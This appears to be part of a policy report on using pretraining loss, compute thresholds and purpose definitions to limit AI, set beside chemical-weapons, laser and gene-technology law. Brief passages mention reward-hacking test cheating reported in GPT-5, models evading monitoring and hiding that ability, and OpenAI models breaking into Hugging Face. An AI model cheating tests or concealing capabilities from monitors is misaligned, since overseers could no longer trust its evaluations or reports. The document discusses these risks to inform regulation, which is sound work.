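loss = −(1/*N*) × (ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ)

A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of about 0.69, and one that always gave it a quarter would have a loss of about 1.39. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss, so these models would have perplexities of 2 and 4. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between.

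GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 on OpenAI's dataset and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A model at about 0.76 began to produce the groundbreaking mathematics, and Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities between 0.68 and 0.70. He proposed that developers commit not to cross "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements", until people's ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a concrete milestone. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, hoped that the whole field would agree on such limits. The limits would be voluntary, but a legislature could copy the idea.

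Loss is a useful trigger because it reflects better algorithms as well as more compute, so a developer that trains an excellent model with few operations still records a low loss. Most Claude models of 2026 fell below the American compute threshold because better algorithms let Anthropic train them with few operations. A developer can also estimate the final loss beforehand from smaller runs, then monitor it during training and stop at the limit. Kaplan, of Anthropic, agrees that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

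OpenAI's scale cannot be used to predict which abilities will appear at which level. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody on Earth had predicted where particular capabilities would fall on it. A legislature that set a limit of 0.70 would be guessing which abilities lay beyond it. Pachocki listed as one difficulty with his proposal that loss is detached from practical evaluations, and he acknowledged that nobody knows how low loss can go.

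### How quickly OpenAI's loss has fallen

In an analysis for METR, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) examined OpenAI's loss figures for 13 models, measured on a fixed set of held-out data from the company's codebase. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year between 2022 and early 2026, then by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, 7.1 times the earlier rate. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the earlier rate but less than five months at the new one, so a developer might pass a proposed limit while legislators were still debating it.

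Several people doubt that the change is as dramatic as it looks. gw (2026), in the LessWrong post *gw's Shortform*, attributes part of the steep fall to catching up. According to gw, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then fixed its problems and applied the accumulated research all at once in a model that appeared around March 2026. Mowshowitz's reading of the data fits this explanation. He points out that OpenAI's pretraining hardly improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were almost three years apart. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts that, but notes that OpenAI admits the held-out dataset is small.

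Broader measures of capability did not show the same break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's hypothesis, from a research note of 5 December, that differences in how well models use many output tokens could explain the discrepancy. Two models that predict the next token equally well may gain different amounts from reasoning through a long answer. If the hypothesis is right, a limit on loss and a limit on capability would take effect at different times, and a regulator could infer little about one date from the other.

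### Similar losses, different abilities

Kaplan answered Pachocki on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's loss curve and arguing that loss alone is a poor basis for a limit. He objected mainly that loss doesn't account for reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index.

The scores come from Anthropic's adaptation of the index described in Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. The method assigns each model an ability and each benchmark a difficulty. The further a model's ability exceeds a benchmark's difficulty, the higher its predicted score. This makes it possible to compare models tested on different benchmarks, if enough of the benchmarks overlap. According to *Epoch AI*, an online reference page about the organisation,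 Anthropic added hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks, and its scores are not directly comparable with Epoch's.

Kaplan found an even wider gap among OpenAI's models, whose figures oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reproduces.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

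If developers had agreed not to go below 0.90, they could have built o3 but not GPT-4.5, the weaker of the two. The limit would have been both over-inclusive and under-inclusive. A capability index is a better guide here. However, outsiders cannot check an index that rests largely on a company's private tests, and any test in an index can miss an ability for the reasons already described.

Kaplan also objects that a developer can change its loss by changing how it trains the model or formats the evaluation. Finally, a limit would encourage developers to focus more on reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that reinforcement learning has its own alignment problems. A model rewarded for passing a test may learn to cheat on it, and the cheating METR found in GPT-5 suggests this concern is realistic. A badly chosen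 proxy could therefore lead developers to build systems that comply with it but are riskier than those it prevents.

Anthropic proposes combining several measures, including overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research, rather than relying on loss alone. These measures are closer to what people fear, but they bring back the difficulties of capability testing. The ability to evade monitoring is especially hard to test, because a model that has it may also be good at hiding it. Anthropic plans to share data with OpenAI and others, but each company measures loss on its own code, so outsiders can currently compare only the slopes of the two curves.

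### Gaming the number

*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026), written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, examines a simple version of the limit. Under it, developers would not train any model with a lower perplexity than existing ones for at least a few months.

They show how a developer could cheat with a model that never predicts the letter Z. Such a model could be extremely capable, but its loss would be infinite if it gave a probability of zero to a token that appeared. A less conspicuous version would also work. If one token in a thousand contains a Z and the model gives each of them a probability of *e*⁻¹⁰⁰, those tokens would add about 0.1 to the average loss. A model with a true loss of 0.76 would then appear to have a loss of 0.86, not far from GPT-4.5's.

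An auditor would notice the missing letter, but other changes are harder to classify because a developer might have honest reasons for them, such as dividing text into longer tokens. If a model's total loss on a passage is 200, its average loss per token is 0.80 when the passage is divided into 250 tokens and 1.00 when it is divided into 200, though the model predicts the passage equally well. Measuring loss per character would remove this effect. It would not help if a company trained its model to predict several tokens at once, or to fill in missing words, instead of predicting the next token. Larsen and colleagues acknowledge that it may be unclear whether such a company is gaming the limit.

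They would have outside auditors read the training algorithms and inspect the data. Auditors could also train a model a little further to check whether its loss fell quickly, which would reveal ability that the developer had concealed. They think a third party could easily build a shared dataset for comparing companies. Because auditors would need so much access, the limit would be far more demanding to enforce than a compute threshold, which a regulator can check partly through a cloud company's records.

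### Progress that waits behind the limit

A limit on loss does not stop researchers from finding better ways to reduce it. Larsen and colleagues call the resulting unused progress an overhang. Suppose that during a year-long limit, researchers discover methods that would lower the loss by another 0.15, about what OpenAI has recently achieved in a year. When the limit ends, or when one company breaks it, a single training run could use all those methods together. Someone could also steal the methods and give them to a developer that never accepted the limit.

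AI could also keep advancing through reinforcement learning. Larsen and colleagues find it plausible that existing pretrained models are already good enough for reinforcement learning to turn one into a superhuman AI researcher. That system could then help build even more capable ones without any model crossing the perplexity limit.

They nevertheless support the proposal, because they expect auditors to catch the worst gaming and regard the neglect of reinforcement learning as a reason to add other limits. They also argue that an overhang does harm on balance only if the faster progress afterwards outweighs the time gained, and that developers might lift the limit gradually or never. This is a reasonable case for a voluntary agreement that companies can improve as they find its faults. The case is weaker for a criminal statute, because the first company to exploit a fault might do so lawfully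 and keep the model.

Larsen and colleagues would prefer to restrict research on pretraining algorithms too, so that less unused progress builds up. They want a reasonable third party to judge compliance, which Pachocki's post does not provide for. They expect that the standard will need to be amended repeatedly.

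## Catch-all clauses and powers to revise a definition

Legislators who expect a definition to become outdated can add a catch-all clause for whatever it misses, or let someone revise it later. The Chemical Weapons Convention does both. The treaty took effect in 1997 and bans its 193 members from developing, making, stockpiling or using chemical weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) administers it.

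### A purpose definition with a list attached

Article II of the Chemical Weapons Convention counts every toxic chemical as a chemical weapon "except where intended for purposes not prohibited". A chemical is toxic if its action on living processes can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals, whatever its origin or method of production. The permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine, research, protection against chemical weapons, and law enforcement. The type and quantity of the chemical must also suit the purpose.

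Diplomats call this the general purpose criterion. It covers toxic substances, including a vast number of ordinary ones, but exempts most of them because of what people keep them for. A waterworks may hold tonnes of chlorine to disinfect drinking water, but the same chlorine is a chemical weapon if an army holds it to gas soldiers.

Inspectors need something more concrete to look for, so an annex to the treaty lists chemicals in three schedules. Schedule 1 contains those with few or no uses except as weapons, and Schedule 3 contains those that industry uses widely. Members must declare certain activities with listed chemicals and admit inspectors. The annex, as reproduced by the OPCW (2019), states that the schedules "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons", so a chemical that is on none of them, such as chlorine, can still count as one.

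The schedules make some violations much easier to prove. If inspectors find an undeclared plant making a Schedule 1 chemical, its operators have broken the rules whatever they meant to do with the product. For an unlisted chemical, an accuser has to show what it was for.

### Novichoks before and after listing

Novichoks are a group of nerve agents that Soviet chemists developed from the 1970s. According to *Updating the CWC* (Costanzi and Koblentz, 2020), Western governments knew about them by the 1990s but did not ask to add them to the schedules. They feared that doing so would expose their intelligence sources and draw attention to a new kind of weapon. Some of the governments that negotiated the schedules therefore knew they were incomplete.

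On 4 March 2018 someone used a Novichok to poison Sergei Skripal, a former Russian agent living in Salisbury, England, and his daughter. Britain accused Russia, which denied involvement. In June a couple in nearby Amesbury found a discarded perfume bottle containing the Novichok, and one of them, Dawn Sturgess, died.

The chemical was on no schedule, but the general purpose criterion already prohibited making or using it to poison people. Nobody had to read an old word more broadly to cover it, as the House of Lords had done with "embryo". However, because the schedules omitted Novichoks, no member had been obliged to declare a laboratory that made them.

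Closing that gap took 27 months, even though the treaty has a shortened procedure for technical changes to its annexes. Kelle (2022), in *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals*, traces the steps. The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two families of chemicals in October 2018. The OPCW's Executive Council recommended the proposal in January 2019, and it would have become final if no member had objected within 90 days. Russia objected in April, after the council had rejected Russia's own five-part proposal because members disagreed about one part. Russia later dropped that part.

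Members approved both proposals by consensus on 27 November 2019. The OPCW's *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019) records the decision on the two families. The changes took effect on 7 June 2020, 180 days after the OPCW notified members, according to OPCW guidance (2020). If nobody had objected, the two families could have been on the list about eight months earlier.

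The American, Canadian and Dutch proposal defined each family by a fixed chemical core with four places where the attached groups can vary. Kelle estimates how many chemicals that covers. There are 879 possible carbon chains of up to ten atoms, leaving out rings. Two of the places can hold any of these chains or a hydrogen atom, which gives 880 options each. The other two places are interchangeable, so they allow 386,760 different pairs of chains:

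880 × 880 × 386,760 ≈ 3 × 10¹¹

Russia's versions of the same two families covered only seven chemicals. Russia objected that some of the 300 billion chemicals in the broader versions might not be very toxic. That is probably true, but it is a weak objection to a list of this kind. Costanzi and Koblentz write that the OPCW's scientific advisers reportedly found no peaceful uses for Novichoks, so a broad entry inconveniences hardly anyone.

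A narrow entry turned out to be the greater problem. One addition from Russia's proposal named a single chemical. In April 2020 Costanzi and Koblentz warned that this left its close relatives unlisted and urged members to add them and another missing family of chemicals. That August, about ten weeks after the new entries took effect, someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny. The OPCW (2020) reported that the poison resembled chemicals in two of the new entries but was not listed.

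The general purpose criterion covered that poison too, but it was hard to enforce. Russia suggested a visit by OPCW experts, which never took place. In October 2021 Britain and 44 other members formally put questions to Russia, and according to Kelle the documents it sent back did not address them. The treaty also allows a member to demand an inspection of another's territory at short notice, but the countries that questioned Russia had not done so when Kelle wrote. He doubted that an inspection would establish who was responsible, and expected it to divide the members further.

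### Proving what something is for

The main weakness of a purpose definition is that someone has to prove intent. A government accused of making a nerve agent can reply that its laboratory needed a few grams to test gas masks, which the treaty permits. Investigators then have to infer the real purpose from quantities, equipment, documents and witnesses. The treaty's condition about types and quantities helps when the amount is large, because nobody needs ten tonnes of nerve agent to test masks, but it doesn't help with an assassination, which requires very little.

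A definition based on purpose can also cover too much when the intent is obvious. Congress copied the treaty's definition almost word for word into a criminal statute in 1998. Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist in Pennsylvania, later learned that her husband had fathered a child with her closest friend. She spread two toxic chemicals on the friend's car door, mailbox and doorknob at least 24 times, hoping to give her a rash. The friend suffered one minor burn on her thumb, which she rinsed with water. Federal prosecutors charged Bond with using a chemical weapon, and a judge sentenced her to six years in prison.

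The words of the statute seemed to fit, since the chemicals were toxic and revenge is not a peaceful purpose. An appeal court accepted this reading but acknowledged that it could turn every "kitchen cupboard and cleaning cabinet in America" into a potential weapons store. The US Supreme Court overturned the conviction in *Bond v. United States* (2014). Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that ordinary assaults are a matter for the states, and that Congress had not clearly said it wanted to change that. His argument depends on the American division of powers, so a court elsewhere could read the same words and convict.

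The *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) uses a narrower purpose definition. It prohibits using or transferring laser weapons "specifically designed" to permanently blind the naked eye, or an eye with glasses or contact lenses, even if the weapons also have other combat functions. Armies may still use lasers to measure distances, guide bombs and damage an enemy's optical equipment. The protocol does not cover blindness that results incidentally from such uses, but armies must take all feasible precautions to avoid it.

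Countries adopted the protocol in October 1995, before armies had widely fielded blinding lasers, although a Chinese model was already on offer for export. According to the Acronym Institute, weapons as small as a rifle, able to blind people several kilometres away, had been close to large-scale production. The United States still opposed any ban in January 1995. Laser Focus World's *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons* quotes its delegate, Michael Matheson, as saying that the difficulties for legitimate military lasers outweighed the humanitarian benefits. The protocol addressed much of that concern by covering only weapons "specifically designed" to blind.

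They also made the ban easier to avoid. A manufacturer could describe a powerful laser as a weapon against cameras and gunsights, even though it would blind anyone looking through them. An investigator would then need design documents or test results to show that blinding people was one of the laser's intended functions. The laser protocol has no inspectors who could look for such evidence, unlike the treaty on chemical weapons.

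Definitions based on purpose work poorly for dangers that nobody intends. A ban on AI designed for cyberattacks would probably not have covered the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face, because they were general-purpose. Laws on AI therefore rely more on thresholds, which someone has to keep up to date.

### The Commission's power over the 10²⁵ threshold

*Article 51* of the EU's AI Act requires the European Commission to change the compute threshold "when necessary" for it to reflect the state of the art. The Commission does this by delegated act. Parliament and the Council then have three months to object and can extend that period by another three. The Act sets no deadline for the Commission to start this process.

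Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that by July 2025 France and Germany were pressing for a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies. Yoshua Bengio and other experts also supported a revision. In February 2026 the Commission included a review of the threshold in its priorities for the year, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). But in April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission had still not committed to a change, although dozens of models were expected to pass the threshold within months.

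The Commission appears not to have changed the 10²⁵ threshold by early December 2026. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline since updated, explains that Parliament and the Council amended other parts of the Act in May 2026. The official text from late July still had 10²⁵. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, described meetings of the Act's two main advisory bodies in mid-November and mentioned no new threshold. Even if the Commission had adopted one that autumn, the three months would normally not yet have passed.

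The delay may be partly because the Act does not settle whether the threshold should go up or down. It gives algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as examples of developments that could justify a change, but algorithmic improvements are a reason to lower the threshold, while more efficient hardware is a reason to raise it. If the Commission had raised it to the American figure of 10²⁶ in 2025, most of the Claude models released in 2026 would have fallen below it.

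The Commission could still have designated those models individually. That power is the Act's catch-all clause, and it makes an outdated number less dangerous. But someone has to notice each model and make a case for including it, so the clause works better for a few exceptions than for most of a company's products.

### Annual reviews, periodic reviews and expiry dates

California's SB 53 gives officials less power to revise definitions than the vetoed SB 1047, which would have let a state agency reset the compute threshold by regulation. Under SB 53, from 1 January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", but only the legislature can change them. The department must consider whether developers could tell before training that a definition would apply to them,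 and whether outsiders could verify this.

An annual review helps collect evidence, but it does not speed up legislation. If the department recommends a lower threshold on 1 January 2027 and legislators pass it that autumn, the new number would normally take effect in January 2028, 27 months after Newsom signed SB 53. If training efficiency keeps improving sixfold a year, a developer could by then use about 1.8 × 10²⁴ operations to match a model that took 10²⁶ operations to train at the time of the signing.

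Australia's Gene Technology Act 2000 defines gene technology broadly and lets regulations exclude particular techniques. The national regulator reviews those regulations periodically, and in October 2016 it began a review that covered gene editing. Since October 2019, an organism has not counted as genetically modified if an editing enzyme cut its DNA and the cell repaired the cut without a template to copy. The organism still counts if the laboratory supplied a template.

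That is a more detailed definition by technique, so it may need revising again when new editing methods appear. But Australia settled the status of the simplest edits without a court case or a new Act. Elected politicians also kept some control, because state governments had to support the change and the Senate could have cancelled it, though senators voted down a Greens motion to do so.

A sunset clause forces legislators to reconsider a law by giving it an expiry date. California added its outcome definition of cloning when its first ban was about to expire, without waiting for a cloned child or a court ruling. The drawback is that a law lapses if legislators cannot agree on a replacement, even if most of it works well. Deadlock therefore benefits people who want no restriction. Under an annual review, deadlock leaves the old definition in force, which benefits people who are content with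 the existing restriction.

### How long revisions took

| Rule | Event that exposed the problem | New rule in effect | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| British ban on implanting cloned embryos | High Court ruling, 15 November 2001 | 4 December 2001 | 19 days |
| New Zealand's list of exempt breeding treatments | High Court ruling, May 2014 | 2016 | About 2 years |
| Chemical weapons schedules | Salisbury poisoning, 4 March 2018 | 7 June 2020 | 27 months |
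| Australian gene technology regulations | Regulator's review, from October 2016 | October 2019 | 3 years |
| American rule on engineered plants | Bluegrass decision, July 2011 | 2020, until a judge struck it down in 2024 | About 9 years |
| EU rules on gene-edited plants | EU Court ruling, July 2018 | July 2028 | 10 years |
| EU compute threshold for AI | Governments seeking a change by July 2025 | Unchanged in early December 2026 | At least 16 months so far |

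The periods in the table run from when each problem became hard to ignore to when lawmakers acted. An earlier starting point would make them longer. Western governments had known about Novichoks for some twenty years before Salisbury, and the Commission had been studying new plant-breeding methods since 2007.

Britain acted quickly mainly because almost everyone agreed on the result, and the emergency Act did not cover the research that divided Parliament. The High Court had also suddenly made a widely feared practice lawful, so delay was obviously risky.

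The EU ruling on gene editing had the opposite effect, since it placed edited crops under strict rules. Waiting hurt breeders, and opponents of the crops had no reason to hurry. Parliament and the Council then had to agree on which plants to exempt, how to count their mutations and how to label their seed. The last two of the ten years are a deliberate delay to give officials time to write the procedures and guidance.

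However, regulators do not always move quickly to close a gap that leaves something risky unregulated. The American rule had such a gap after the bluegrass decision, but APHIS had less reason to hurry because the grass had caused no disaster.

Much of the delay over chemical weapons came from the need for so many countries to agree. But the general purpose criterion reduced the harm from the delay because the poisonings were already unlawful under it. Only declarations and inspections had to wait. A catch-all clause can allow time to revise a list when the conduct is plainly wrong and the only doubt is whether the list mentions it. It would allow much less time for frontier AI, where people disagree about which systems are dangerous enough to restrict.

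The compute threshold is the only case in the table where officials could start the change on their own and still had not made it. Delegation means legislators don't have to pass a new law, but officials still have to choose a number and face the same disagreements.

### Objections to letting officials revise the definition

Companies and governments have a reason to lobby any official who can change a threshold. France and Germany wanted a higher one to help their own industries, and had not shown that models just above the 10²⁵ threshold were safe. Interest groups lobby legislators too, but outsiders can usually follow votes and debates in a legislature more easily than talks between governments and the Commission. The gene-editing regulation partly addresses this problem by requiring the Commission to publish a scientific justification before it changes the numerical criteria for exempt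 plants. The AI Act would be better with a similar requirement for its compute threshold.

A movable threshold also makes planning harder. Developers plan training runs months ahead, so lowering it could impose duties on a project already under way. Bertuzzi describes the European decision as a test of how adaptable rules fit with legal predictability. A notice period would deal with most of this problem, as the 180-day period did for chemical weapons. Keeping the threshold unchanged does not guarantee certainty either, because developers have known since 2025 that it might change, but not when.

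A more basic objection is that legislators lose control. EU law allows the Commission to amend only the non-essential parts of an Act, yet the compute threshold largely determines which companies must evaluate their models and report serious incidents. A large enough increase could exempt nearly all of them. However, Parliament and the Council chose to delegate this decision, told the Commission to follow the state of the art, and can block a change or withdraw the power. These controls can work if members of Parliament and national governments have the expertise to use them within a few months.

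They would work less well for a threshold that defines a crime. If officials could lower the cap in a ban on large training runs, they could turn lawful research into an offence without a vote. A legislature could reduce that risk by applying a lower cap only to training runs that have not yet begun, and by requiring its own approval within a fixed time. Some developers would then rush to start runs before the change.
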